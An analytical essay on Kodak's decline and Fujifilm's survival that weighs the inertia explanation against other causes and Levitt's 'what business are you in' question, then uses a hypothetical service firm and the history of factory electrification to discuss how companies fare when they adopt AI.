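Kodak lost money by moving into digital too soon. "We thought that digital would come fast," said George Fisher, the chief executive from late 1993, and when it did not, the company had to find an interim strategy. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute large losses in Kodak's digital division to its overestimate of how fast digital would come. People who tell companies not to be the next Kodak rarely mention that it was early.

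### What Kodak built and sold

Vinokurova and Kapoor make the most thorough case against the inertia explanation. They had interviewed 23 people for the 2022 draft and 27 by the 2023 version. The interviewees ranged from project managers to a chief executive and had spent an average of 24 years at the company. Because memories of a failure can be faulty or self-serving, Vinokurova and Kapoor also read Kodak's annual reports from 1958 to 2006, its securities filings from 1968 to 2012, executives' speeches, the staff newspaper and analysts' reports. Some interviewees had kept forecasting models and notes from the time.

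They used this material, mainly the letters to shareholders in the annual reports, to build a timeline of 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007. Ten of these were product launches. Managers use such letters to describe what they are proud of, so the letters are a poor record of what Kodak shelved, though a good one of what it launched.

The interviews revealed that in the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief tried to find a buyer for the whole company, and discussed mergers with Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble, among others. They also considered buying Apple, which was struggling, but expected the two cultures to clash. Managers confident that film would last would hardly have tried to sell Kodak while film was still profitable. Nobody bought the company, which suggests that outsiders saw no easy way to fix it either.

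Kodak assigned 22 researchers to sensors in 1972, three years before Sasson's prototype, and they had a working device by 1979. In 1986 the company built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. A black-and-white camera that used this sensor could produce a 4-by-6-inch print about as sharp as one from film. The camera cost at least $11,500, and Kodak sold it for scientific and industrial work.

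In 1991, Kodak introduced the DCS, a Nikon film camera fitted with Kodak electronics, for professional photographers. Kodak had sold 974 by 1994, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. Those sales brought in less than $25 million over about three years, while Govatos put the losses on electronic photography at $200 million or more in a single year.

For everyone else, Kodak sold the Photo CD from 1992. Customers still took pictures on film, and the photofinisher returned the developed film with a disc of high-resolution scans that they could view on a television with a special player. Scholars have since described it as a timid, incremental step, but journalists at the time saw it differently. In 1993, a Forbes writer took it as a sign that computers would someday absorb photography. Both views have some merit, since the Photo CD is what a company might design if it understood digital images very well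 and still wanted to sell film.

The Photo CD also reflected Kodak's idea of quality. Each disc held about 100 pictures of roughly 18 megapixels, and Kodak hoped the difference in resolution would make electronic cameras look unacceptable. In 1982 Walter Fallon, then chief executive, had said that matching a frame of 35 mm film would take about 18.5 million sensor elements. But four-fifths of the film cameras in use at the time cost less than $50, and a digital camera with a little over two million pixels could equal their pictures. Kodak was measuring its competitors against a standard that most of its own customers did not reach. If managers took much comfort from the 18 million figure, they overestimated how much time they had.

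Kodak designed and manufactured the Apple QuickTake 100, the first digital camera to sell in quantity. Apple launched it in 1994 and sold 80,000 in the first year, roughly eight times as many digital cameras as all companies together had sold before. Kodak followed with cameras under its own name, including, in 1997, the first megapixel model for less than $1,000. In 1999 Business Week preferred the picture quality of Kodak's DC240 to that of cameras from Sony and Fujifilm. By 2004 Kodak led the American digital camera market, which surprised observers who had doubted that a film company could compete with Sony and Hewlett-Packard.

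But one of the ten launches supports the critics, because it shows that part of the company was still starting new film businesses, whatever its planners expected. In 1996 Kodak introduced Advantix, a new film format with its own cameras. In its letter to shareholders, Kodak called Advantix the most impressive and far-reaching achievement since colour film. Film sales began to fall five years later, and Kodak stopped making the cameras in 2004.

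### What Kodak was reluctant to sell

The best evidence of inertia dates from 1989, fourteen years after the first prototype. By then Sasson and a camera designer, Robert Hills, had built about half a dozen digital cameras by hand. Each camera had a Kodak sensor of more than a million pixels, stored pictures on a memory card and looked like an ordinary one. Fewer than ten people had worked on them. Sasson says in his University of Virginia School of Medicine lecture that the team took the cameras to the marketing department for professional photography and asked whether it could sell them. The marketers said that they could but wouldn't, "not if it comes at the expense of one film camera."

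This camera is a much better example of fear of cannibalisation than the 1975 prototype, because the product worked. Kodak abandoned it and brought out the DCS two years later. Kodak sold few of those, so abandoning the earlier camera probably cost it little revenue. It may have lost more in experience, since Sasson's team knew it was ahead of Sony and Canon and that both would catch up quickly. Kodak did patent the camera's design, and the patent later became one of the most valuable in its licensing business.

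The same department's customers had already caused trouble. In 1989 CBS News used a Kodak machine to send still pictures from Tiananmen Square over a telephone line after the Chinese government shut down its satellite link. CBS wanted to run a story about the device. Kodak's management refused, because it did not want to anger photographers who worked on film, and agreed only when the head of the division promised that nobody would mention Kodak. (The name appeared on the machine's start-up screen anyway.)

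Kodak's motive for leaving its name off the QuickTake is unclear. In WTOP's *Inventor of 1st digital camera* (2023), Sasson says that "we were still afraid of cannibalizing film" and that the company had the technology but no business plan for it. Vinokurova and Kapoor describe the arrangement as a deliberate partnership by a group that Kodak had formed in 1992 to make cameras for other companies. Kodak did not hide its role from investors, since its 1994 annual report mentions the camera twice. It could have wanted both to protect film sales and to build a business supplying other companies.

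Resistance to print kiosks within Kodak came from a habit of protecting existing customers, not from fear for film profits, so it is a case of routine more than of incentive. The kiosks let people copy a photograph in a shop, and Sasson led the engineering of the printer inside them. They used a special printing material that only Kodak could make, with a margin of about 70%, which made them close to ideal for a company that depended on consumables. The American and European regions resisted them because wedding photographers earned money from extra prints and would object to a machine that copied them. The Australian region adopted the kiosks in late 1993 and did very well, and Kodak launched them in the United States in 1997. They became its only profitable product combining film and digital technology.

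Bill Lloyd, who became Kodak's chief technology officer in the 2000s, told The Bulletin that the company seemed to have developed "antibodies" against anything that might compete with film. After five years there, he was still discovering technologies that its laboratories had developed and then neglected. His account is evidence both that Kodak invented a good deal and that it neglected much of what it invented.

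### Screens, prints and Ofoto

In 1976 the managers asked Sasson why anyone would want to look at pictures on a screen. Nobody had a good answer, and Kodak decided not to develop his camera partly because customers weren't interested in viewing pictures that way. That judgement was sensible for about thirty years. Kodak tested it, in a way, with the Photo CD, which let people look at pictures on a television. The Photo CD made no profit, while kiosks that made paper prints did. Managers who learned from this would have concluded that paper prints were the profitable business.

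This affected how Kodak used Ofoto, the photo-sharing site it bought in 2001, three years before Facebook launched. Kodak treated the site largely as a way to sell prints.

A reader who commented on Shih's article doubted that Kodak could have become Facebook, because photography had become a small part of much more general products, for which Kodak had no particular talent. In 2001 there was also no proven way to make much money from people looking at each other's pictures for free, whereas prints could be sold. Kodak's securities filings for 2003 and 2004 describe it as helping people "take, share, print and view images", so its managers had certainly noticed sharing and viewing, but they expected to be paid for the printing.

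Unlike the belief in film profits, the belief in prints meets the test, because it was false and led Kodak to spend a fortune on home printers. Kodak's history may have made its managers more willing to believe in prints, but people with no film business to protect made the same mistake. Vinokurova and Kapoor note that Kodak entered inkjet printing partly because industry forecasts were for people to print more and more digital pictures. The value inversion that let screens replace prints surprised most of the industry.

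### Whose account to trust

Most of what people know about decisions inside Kodak comes from those who took part in them. Shih, who rejects the idea that Kodak's managers recognised the threat too late, was president of its digital imaging business from 1997 to 2003, so he is defending his own record. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed both him and Fisher, among others, so their history is not fully independent support for his article. A commenter on Shih's article, who had worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, suggested that the important years came before Shih arrived.

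Sasson is not a neutral source either. He is an engineer whose marketing colleagues turned down his camera, and he tells most of his stories decades after the events. Vinokurova and Kapoor also interviewed him. The executives tend to blame the market, where there was little profit to find, and the engineers tend to blame the executives. Both explanations are roughly what one would expect, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

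Records from the time support the claim that Kodak invested early, including patents, launch dates, prices and an analyst's complaint in 1992. The evidence of reluctance is mostly testimony, but it comes from several people with different interests, including Bill Lloyd, who arrived too late to take part in the decisions he criticised. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept that inertia probably affected some of Kodak's choices, as it does in many established companies, but they deny that it can explain the failure.

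The length of the delays suggests that inertia was not the main cause of Kodak's failure. The refusal in 1989 delayed a professional digital camera by about two years, and resistance to kiosks delayed them in the United States by three to four years. There were probably other, unrecorded delays. Even so, Kodak entered the digital camera market early and led it in the United States two years after digital cameras overtook film, yet it made very little money from them. If inertia had been the main cause, Kodak should have entered late and lost the market to faster competitors.

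## What business was Kodak in?

Kodak made copiers, drugs and digital cameras as well as film, although the standard lesson also faults its managers for thinking they were in the film business. Its main competitor, Fujifilm, went into cosmetics and medical equipment. The two companies' results show roughly how different definitions of Kodak's business would have worked out.

### Levitt's argument

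Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School popularized the question. In *Marketing Myopia* (1960), he argued that when an industry stops growing, the cause is bad management, not a saturated market. His main example was the American railroads. The need to move people and goods kept growing, but cars, trucks and planes met it. In Levitt's view, the railroads lost these customers because their managers believed they were in the railroad business rather than the transportation business. He thought Hollywood had made the same mistake by treating television as a threat to movies, when it was a new way to sell entertainment. He wrote that even buggy whip makers might have survived by making fan belts or air cleaners if they had seen themselves as part of transportation.

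Levitt explained that managers miss such threats because they compare their product with similar products, while the real competition often comes from somewhere else. Dry cleaners, for instance, were losing work to synthetic fibres that needed less dry cleaning rather than to a better way of cleaning wool. Mass production makes the problem worse. Each extra unit lowers the average cost, so managers concentrate on running the plant at full capacity and selling whatever it makes. Both points fit Kodak well. Its film plants needed volume, and demand for prints fell because of phones, which few people in the printing business saw as competitors.

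He was less reliable on timing. He pointed out that drivers want to keep driving, not to buy gasoline, and that they dislike stopping to refuel. He concluded that oil companies had to develop fuel cells and batteries themselves, even if this meant sacrificing their most profitable assets. Writing in 1960, he also suggested that gasoline might already be "on its last legs," but oil companies have made a great deal of money from it since.

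By 1975 the Harvard Business Review had sold more than 265,000 reprints of Levitt's article, and he added a commentary on how readers had used it. Some companies, he wrote, had followed customers' whims so closely that their mass production became almost custom work, at prices customers would not pay. Some had added new lines of business without the controls to run them. Others had designed products too complicated for their buyers, which he compared to "steam shovels for people who haven't yet learned to use spades." Levitt said he had written the article as a manifesto, without claiming to be balanced, and would write it the same way again.

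In *It Wasn't About Technology*, the innovation writer Scott Anthony (2016) gives three possible answers to the question of what business Kodak was in: chemical film, imaging or moment-sharing. He tells managers to answer by naming the problem they solve for customers, never a technology or a product category. That favours moment-sharing, and Anthony thinks Kodak's real failure was not realising that sharing photos online was the new business. He is more cautious than Levitt was in 1960, because he also tells managers to ask what capabilities they would need.

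### Markets and industries

The British economist John Kay objects that the word "business" covers two different things. In his usage, customers' needs define a market, and companies' capabilities define an industry. Washing machines are in the same market as laundries, because both get clothes clean, but in the same industry as refrigerators, because they are similar machines sold through similar shops. A company that follows Levitt's advice can therefore end up in an industry it knows nothing about, even if it understands the market.

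Kay's main example is the oil companies that had come to think of themselves as energy companies and bought coal mines after the oil shock of 1974. Oil and coal compete for some of the same customers, but mining coal takes very different skills from running an oil company, and Kay says the results ranged from disappointing to disastrous. A railroad could likewise have bought planes, but he sees no reason to think it would have run an airline better than anyone else.

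Kay would have companies first identify what they do distinctively well, then look for markets where it gives them an advantage. That strength can be a reputation as well as a technology. He approves of the British retailer Marks & Spencer going into financial services because it could build on its good name with customers. Arthur Weiss, a reader who commented on Shih's article, thought Kodak had answered the question "What do we do?" when it should have answered "What do we do well?"

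In *"Marketing Myopia" Myopia*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2018) makes a similar objection with more ridicule, asking how "a few clever words on a piece of paper" could enable a railroad to fly planes. He mentions a ball-bearing company that restated its mission as "reducing friction", and a writer on planning who thought buggy whip makers could have moved into self-starters for carriages. Whips and starters shared the idea of making a vehicle move, but no materials, technology, production process or distribution channel. He repeats a joke that the whip makers could equally have defined their business as "flagellation." Still, he thinks it made sense for Amazon to go beyond selling books to delivering packages, because a company can widen its view as long as it respects what it is able to do.

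Levitt had partly answered these objections in advance. In 1960 he praised DuPont, which made nylon, and Corning, which made glass, for constantly looking for new uses for their technical know-how. This is close to what Kay recommends, though Kay points out that neither company moved into substitutes such as cotton or tinplate, and thinks Levitt's own examples refute him. In 1975 Levitt went further, saying that a company could either master a technology and look for markets or master a market and look for products. He did not object to a glass company choosing glass, since the choice had made it look harder at who might use it.

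So Levitt did not ignore skills, but his reply does little to defend the advice he gave to railroads and oil companies. He had written that once an oil company thought of itself as meeting people's transportation needs, "nothing can stop it" from growing profitably. Mintzberg answers that the company's own limited abilities can stop it. On coal, the two sides disagree about the facts. Levitt called the payoff spectacular in 1975, soon after the oil shock. Kay had much more evidence because he was writing about twenty years later, when few of the oil companies' ventures into other kinds of energy had survived.

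Levitt's question seems most useful for finding threats. A manager who asks what customers are trying to do will think of more alternatives they could switch to. Whether the company can make money from any of those alternatives depends on its skills and its competitors. Kodak's managers could have described the company's business in at least four ways: film, imaging, sharing memories, and precision chemistry and coating.

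### A film company

If Kodak was a film company, it should have kept making the best film, cut its costs as demand fell and spent little on anything else. No company was better at this. But according to Fujifilm, demand for film fell to a tenth of its previous level between 2000 and 2010, and skill was not much help against a decline of that size. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001, and Konica Minolta gave up film and cameras in 2006. Shibata, Kodama and Suzuki (2017), in *Managing Ambidextrous Organizations for corporate transformation*, report that Fujifilm's own film business was losing money by 2005.

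Kodak could more sensibly have run film down deliberately and paid the profits out to shareholders, or sold the business early. Shih points to IBM, which from the early 1990s left printers, flat-panel displays, personal computers and disk drives in good time and cut its costs substantially by doing so. But IBM had other businesses to turn to, and Shih thinks the hard part of leaving an old business is having new products to replace it. Film brought in 72% of Kodak's revenue in 2000, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018). An orderly exit might well have left shareholders better off than what Kodak tried, but it would still have meant the end of Kodak.

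### An imaging company

Kodak's managers often did think of it as an imaging company, long before digital cameras were a serious product. Colby Chandler, its president in the 1970s, saw office copiers as a chance to prove that "nobody knows more about imaging technology than Kodak does." Copiers were also extremely profitable for Xerox, which had launched the first successful plain-paper machine in 1959 and charged customers for each copy.

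Kodak spent 12 years developing its own copier, the Ektaprint, and launched it in 1975. It made 70 copies a minute, ten more than Xerox's fastest copier had made a few years earlier, and was the first copier with a microprocessor. IBM, Xerox and Canon later licensed its document feeder. David Kearns, who later ran Xerox, recalled that the effect on Xerox's managers was "as if the atomic bomb had been dropped." By 1978 Kodak had more than half of the high-volume segment, customers who made tens of thousands of copies a month. Vinokurova and Kapoor give a detailed history of the Ektaprint.

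By 1984 Kodak had less than 20% of its copier segment. IBM entered the segment in 1982 and nearly halved Kodak's share. Xerox, which had grown complacent, reorganised its product development and in 1983 released a new series that easily surpassed Kodak's latest model. Xerox also employed 13,500 salespeople and 24,000 service technicians worldwide in 1975, while Kodak's copier unit had at most 500 salespeople and 1,400 technicians.

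Kodak's copier sales grew by 28% a year between 1978 and 1983, while the segment grew by 46% a year. Over five years, Kodak's sales rose to about 3.4 times their starting level and the segment's to about 6.6 times. That difference alone would cut a share of one half to about a quarter. "You can't add resources fast enough," said the Kodak vice-president in charge of copiers.

The business lost about $30 million a year in its first five years. Kodak bought IBM's copier sales and service operation in 1988, but the copier division lost $360 million in 1989 and made only $5 million in 1990. In 1996 Kodak sold its copier sales and service business for $688 million.

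Copiers are an awkward case for Kay. Kodak chose a business that drew on its strengths, much as he advises, and built what was probably the best machine available. Kay could answer that sales and service are capabilities too, and that Xerox was stronger in both. That is true, but in 1975 Kodak would have had to predict how well Xerox would respond, which Xerox's own managers did not know.

Digital cameras were the obvious product for an imaging company, but Kodak earned little from them. Fujifilm's record suggests this had more to do with the digital camera business than with Kodak. Fujifilm began research on a digital camera in 1977 and later sent five engineers to a university laboratory for three years to learn about semiconductors. By 2000 it was making its own image sensors and had 23% of the world digital camera market. Its share fell to 8% by 2008 as competitors cut prices and moved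 production to cheaper countries. Kodak's share of the American market fell from 27% in 1999 to 7% in 2010, according to Forrester's *How (Not) To Evolve Your Business Model*, although it recovered for a time in between.

Making digital cameras required different skills from making film. Kodak's engineers invented a good deal of the digital technology, but the company had organised its research around chemistry. Of the 1,669 people at its main laboratory in 1970, 548 were chemists and 28 were electrical engineers.

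### A company for sharing memories

If Kodak had defined its business as sharing memories, it would have had reason to treat prints as only one way for people to show each other their pictures, and to build websites and phone apps as well. Anthony imagines what it could have done with Ofoto, the photo site it bought in 2001. Kodak might have renamed it Kodak Moments, let people add news and personal updates, and in 2010 hired a young engineer, Kevin Systrom, to make a mobile version. In reality, Systrom co-founded Instagram. In April 2012, Kodak sold Ofoto for less than $25 million, and Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which was 18 months old and had 13 employees.

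Kodak had some of what it needed. It had a famous brand, which the consultancy Interbrand ranked fourth among all brands in 1996. It also had people who understood online services. Stephen Waybright, a former Kodak engineer who commented on Shih's article, ran a project in 1990 that produced fantasy photographs for visitors to the Epcot theme park and could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. By about 1993 he wanted to open the printing service to people with Apple computers and build a photo-sharing site around it. He says Kodak wanted digital businesses only if they would not take sales from film.

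Waybright's idea shows that somebody at Kodak could imagine the service, but it is much weaker evidence that Kodak could have beaten everyone else trying to build one. Instagram succeeded without a famous name, a photographic laboratory or relationships with drugstores, so Kodak's advantages can't have mattered much in that market. Anthony also compares Ofoto with the winner, but few of the photo sites that started around 2001 became valuable, and an ordinary one could not have replaced Kodak's profits on film.

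Even the winner, Instagram, sold for only $1 billion, less than 4% of Kodak's market value in 1996. It later became worth far more, but as part of Facebook, which already had a huge audience and an advertising business. To earn that money, Kodak would have had to become an advertising company, which its film business had not prepared it to do.

### A chemistry and coating company

Kodak's most unusual skills were in making complex chemicals and laying them down in thin, exact layers. A company that defined itself by these skills should have looked for other products that needed them, including products unrelated to pictures. Kodak tried this on a large scale in the 1980s, when it went into pharmaceuticals.

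Kodak had reasons to think it could succeed in the drug business. Decades of film research had left it with a library of 500,000 chemical compounds, and in 1986 it hired a drug company to test them for medical uses. Its managers were especially interested in cancer, where a drug's benefits might outweigh the compounds' toxicity. Kodak still could not get drugs through approval and sell them worldwide, so it looked for a company that could.

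In January 1988 Hoffmann-La Roche made a hostile bid for Sterling Drug. Kodak outbid it, paying $5.1 billion, a 62% premium over Sterling's share price before the bidding. Analysts thought this was far too much for a company with weak research that sold mostly over-the-counter medicines, which had lower margins than prescription drugs. Kodak borrowed the money, which raised debt from 35% to more than half of its financing, and Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating from AA to A-.

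The business then did better than its reputation suggests. Sterling's most promising heart drugs disappointed in clinical trials, and a wave of mergers created competitors with much larger research budgets. But in 1991 Kodak's health division, which included Sterling, brought in 25% of the company's revenue and 26% of its earnings. The analyst who had joked about the dog admitted two years later that the drug business was improving. In 1994 Kodak sold it in three parts.

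| Part of Sterling | Buyer | Price, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescription drugs | Elf Sanofi | 1.675 |
| Over-the-counter drugs | SmithKline Beecham | 2.93 |
| Home and personal care products | Reckitt & Colman | 1.55 |
| Total | | 6.155 |

Kodak therefore got back about a billion dollars more than it had paid, a gain of only about 3% a year over six years, before counting the profits Sterling earned, Kodak's further investment in it and the interest on the debt. The investment was poor, but not the disaster that "sold in pieces" implies. Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that the cost of the debt made it hard for Kodak to keep investing in drugs. Fisher, then the chief executive, recalled that chemicals, photography and drugs were all great businesses that needed capital, but only film was generating much cash.

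Kodak also gave up its chemicals subsidiary, which it spun off in 1994 as Eastman Chemical. George Eastman had founded the subsidiary in 1920, after the First World War showed how much American companies depended on German chemicals, and it made ingredients for film from local timber. After the spin-off, it became a major producer of industrial chemicals, fibres and plastics, and Forrester puts its annual revenue at ten times Kodak's.

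Eastman Chemical is the best argument that Kodak should have seen itself as a chemical company, but it isn't conclusive. When Kodak spun off the subsidiary, Kodak's shareholders received shares in the new company, so those who kept them still benefited from its growth. If Kodak had kept the subsidiary, it might have survived as a chemical company with a shrinking photography business, or it might have spent the subsidiary's profits on inkjet printers.

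Larry Keeley, a consultant who was working with Xerox when Kodak entered copiers, thinks Kodak paid too much attention to its strengths. Keeley (2012), in *The Kodak lie*, writes that its leaders saw the digital shift through their skills in chemistry, optics and film, just when they needed to try something unfamiliar. He adds that the businesses they found this way were tiny next to film. That does not fit the record very well, since copiers and drugs made up a large share of Kodak's sales by 1991. The problem with these businesses was that copiers earned almost nothing and Kodak had borrowed so much to buy its drug business.

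By 1994, Kodak had to choose between serving its photography customers and building on its expertise in chemistry, and it chose the customers. It sold the drug business, spun off chemicals and put its money into helping people take and print pictures, with or without film. This is close to what the standard lesson recommends. Shih says that competing on chemistry and coating instead would have meant "walking away from a great consumer franchise", and that managers don't learn to think that way at business school.

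Kodak has since moved some way towards the other definition. In 2022 it invested in a company that develops batteries for electric vehicles, and offered that company its coating skills from decades of making film.

### How Fujifilm survived

Fujifilm followed the strategy that Kodak abandoned, and is now large and profitable. It reported operating income of ¥350 billion for the year to March 2026, up 6% from the previous year. In 2000, film was about as important to Fujifilm as to Kodak. According to PetaPixel, film-related sales made up 60% of Fujifilm's revenue, somewhat below Kodak's share, and 66% of operating income at both companies.

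Fujifilm's managers were not obviously better at forecasting than Kodak's, though people often credit them with foresight. Hirozo Ueda, who ran research and development in the late 1990s, told Shibata and colleagues that he had thought film and digital photography could coexist. Fujifilm expected demand for film to grow in China and India. It helped develop the film format that Kodak sold as Advantix in 1996, and was still releasing new film cameras in the early 2000s.

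The table combines dates from Shibata and colleagues with two, for 1962 and 2004, from The Shashi's *Fujifilm Holdings*, a corporate history.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1934 | Fujifilm starts making film |
| 1962 | Forms Fuji Xerox, a joint venture to make copiers, with Rank Xerox |
| 1983 | Sells the first digital X-ray system |
| 2000 | World demand for colour film peaks |
| 2001–03 | Reviews all its technologies and looks for markets that could use them |
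| 2003 | Shigetaka Komori becomes chief executive |
| 2004 | Begins a restructuring that cuts about 5,000 jobs |
| 2005 | Film business is losing money |
| 2006 | Starts selling cosmetics |

Fujifilm's review of 2001 to 2003 fits Kay's advice best. The company listed the technologies it had and those it could develop, compared them with present and future markets, and picked six areas for growth, including healthcare, advanced materials and optical devices. Its film and photographic paper laboratories had shared almost nothing, so in 2004 it created a central research organisation that could move engineers to new products as needed. Cosmetics and medical equipment took no sales from film, so they caused less conflict with the old business than digital cameras did.

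Cosmetics became the best-known result. Collagen keeps skin firm and is a main ingredient of film. Fujifilm's researchers knew how to protect it from oxidation, and colleagues who had worked on film emulsions helped them make antioxidant particles small enough to reach deep into the skin. Yuzo Toda, who led the project, remembered that only 2 or 3% of the company supported it. Sales of the main brand passed ¥10 billion in its fourth year.

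Cosmetics were still a tiny part of Fujifilm. In the year to March 2022, cosmetics, drugs and other products in the same group together made up less than 5% of the company's revenue. Healthcare as a whole brought in ¥802 billion, or 32% of revenue, and two-thirds of that came from medical equipment and related systems. Fujifilm's main healthcare business thus resembles the medical-imaging business that Kodak sold in 2007 to pay for its digital plans.

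Copiers helped Fujifilm even more while film was collapsing. Hino (2020), in *富士フイルムの事業構造の転換2000-2012*, a study of how the company's business changed, used its financial statements to challenge the usual story. Fujifilm took control of Fuji Xerox in 2000 because its partner, Xerox, had asked for help, not as part of a strategy. Adding all of Fuji Xerox's sales to Fujifilm's accounts immediately changed the company's mix of business. In 2015, the documents business, mainly Fuji Xerox, still made up 47% of sales, according to Harvard D3's *Fujifilm*, a student essay. The segment that included healthcare and materials made up 38%, and photography about 15%.

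Hino argues that cash from Fuji Xerox and Fujifilm's savings from its good years supported the company until its newer businesses became profitable. Fujifilm also spent about ¥1 trillion on acquisitions, which brought it customers in markets where it had only technology. He calls the saving "strategic patience", meaning that a company keeps its profits and resists spending them on ambitious investments, higher dividends or share buybacks. Kodak had done nearly the opposite in 1988, when it borrowed heavily to buy Sterling.

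Shibata and colleagues give management more credit. They interviewed senior people at Fujifilm, and the company checked their study for accuracy, so it is a good source on what managers did but a weaker one on how much it mattered. Hino relied on Fujifilm's financial accounts, which are better evidence of where the money came from. Both can be right, since the review helped Fujifilm decide what kind of company to become, and its copier business and savings gave it time to make the change.

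Earlier diversification was probably the most important of the possible explanations. Fujifilm had been in copiers since 1962 and in digital X-rays since 1983, and it was selling films for flat screens by the mid-1990s, all before photographic film sales began to fall. Luck also mattered, because Xerox happened to need help in the year demand for photographic film peaked. Foresight mattered less, because Fujifilm began its systematic search for new businesses only after the peak, although it then acted quickly.

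Kodak would have found this hard to copy, because Fujifilm went into copiers as Xerox's partner, while Kodak went in as Xerox's competitor.

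## Replacing a product and making it more cheaply

Kodak and Fujifilm both sold film, and people stopped needing it. Automation that raises productivity is different because customers keep buying the same product, which costs less to make.

Both terms describe what a technology does to a particular seller, so AI could be a pivotal change for one company and productivity automation for another. The warning not to become the next Kodak assumes a pivotal change. A company facing productivity automation has a more ordinary problem, which it can usually solve by adopting the technology.

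### A service firm adopts AI

In a hypothetical example, a service firm sells 100 units of work a year, such as tax returns or translated contracts, for 100 each. Each unit costs the firm 80, so its profit is 20 per unit and 2,000 a year. AI then cuts the cost per unit to 60.

If no competitor adopts AI, the firm can keep charging 100, and its profit per unit doubles from 20 to 40. But competitors can usually buy the same AI. Suppose they all adopt it and set prices as they did before, by adding 25% to their costs. The price falls to 75 and the profit per unit to 15. A firm without AI still spends 80 per unit, so it loses 5 on each one.

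Now suppose that customers start using AI to do most of this work themselves, and the firm's sales fall to 30 units. When the firm sold 100 units, each cost 60, of which 40 was variable cost and 20 was the unit's share of 2,000 in fixed costs, such as rent and permanent staff. Selling 30 units at 75 brings in 2,250. The firm spends 1,200 on variable costs and still spends 2,000 on fixed costs, so it loses 950.

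| Situation | Units sold | Price | Cost per unit | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Only this firm adopts AI | 100 | 100 | 60 | 4,000 |
| Every firm adopts AI | 100 | 75 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Every firm except this one adopts AI | 100 | 75 | 80 | −500 |
| This firm adopts AI, but customers do most of the work themselves | 30 | 75 | 107 | −950 |

A firm that is losing money because its competitors use AI can turn a loss of 500 into a profit of 1,500 by adopting it too. Adoption does much less for a firm whose customers have left. If the whole saving from AI is in variable costs, adoption cuts that firm's loss from 1,550 to 950. To break even on sales of 30 units, it would still have to cut its fixed costs by almost half or raise its price to about 107, when the customers who left were unwilling to pay 75.

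Adopting AI does not necessarily make the firm richer, either. Once every firm has adopted it, this one earns 500 a year less than before, while its customers pay 2,500 less. This assumes that firms keep a 25% markup. If they instead kept their old profit of 20 a unit, the price would be 80 and profits would not change. Lower prices might also bring in more work, and at a price of 75 the firm would earn its old 2,000 again if it sold about 115 units.

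### Electric motors in old factories

Factories switched slowly from steam to electricity, a large historical example of productivity automation. A factory probably first used an electric motor to run machinery in 1883. Devine's history of the change, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), reports that steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for machinery at the turn of the century. By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78%.

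In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room might stop until somebody repaired it.

At first, manufacturers mostly just replaced steam engines with electric motors. When a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, switched to electricity in the 1890s, it put the motors in the basement near the engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now get its power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

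Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually they gave every machine its own motor. Once machines no longer needed the shafts, managers could arrange them in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how this led to single-storey factories in which materials moved faster and more reliably. The buildings were also cheaper because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and a factory could change one department without shutting down the others. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that a factory could not get these results just by swapping its steam engine for a motor.

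The gains came late and were large. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Devine's figures imply that manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Replacing these buildings full of shafts did not pay until power became cheaper and companies were investing in new plants anyway. David and Wright attribute only part of the 1920s productivity gains to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers another strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

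Most manufacturers went on selling the same kinds of goods, as a textile mill with electric motors still sold cloth. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Some older plants survived despite changing slowly, and were still using a motor to turn the old line shafts in the 1960s. Companies that made factory steam engines were in a much worse position, because their customers no longer needed them.

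Economists who study AI often expect a similar delay. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites Paul David (1990) and others to show that gains from major technologies often arrive late and depend on changes in organisations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives slow reorganisation as a likely reason why AI's effects across the economy had so far been modest.

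Electrification is a good guide to how companies reorganise around a new technology, but not to whether they keep their customers. People who bought cloth could not conveniently weave it at home with electric motors, while a firm's clients can often use the same AI models as the firm. The delay could also be much shorter with AI, because a company doesn't need a new building to use it.

### Whether a company's skills remain useful

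In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished competence-enhancing technological changes, which build on what established companies already know, from competence-destroying ones, which require new skills. One of their examples of a competence-destroying change was the float process for making glass. Adner and Lieberman point out that it was hard to master but its advantage was clear from the start.

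That distinction concerns whether a company can make the new thing, while the one between pivotal change and productivity automation concerns whether customers will still pay for what the company sells. A change can require new skills without reducing demand for the product, as when glassmakers had to learn the float process but their customers still wanted glass.

| | Customers keep buying the product | Customers buy much less of it |
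| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's skills remain useful | Textile mills after electrification | Headhunters after LinkedIn |
| The company needs new skills | Glassmakers after the float process | Film makers after digital photography |

Headhunters first used LinkedIn to find candidates, and then companies' own recruiters began using it too. Companies had less need to hire headhunters, even though the headhunters were no worse at judging people than before. When Kodak lost its film customers, it also needed new skills.

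A company that needs new skills is in less trouble if it can acquire them. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two major changes in the search for cancer drugs, both of which made old skills obsolete. Established drug companies kept up with newcomers when they could get all the new skills they needed. When one crucial skill was hard to get, they fell behind only the newcomers that had it. This is fairly encouraging for established companies that can rent AI models from a supplier, although their competitors can rent the same ones.

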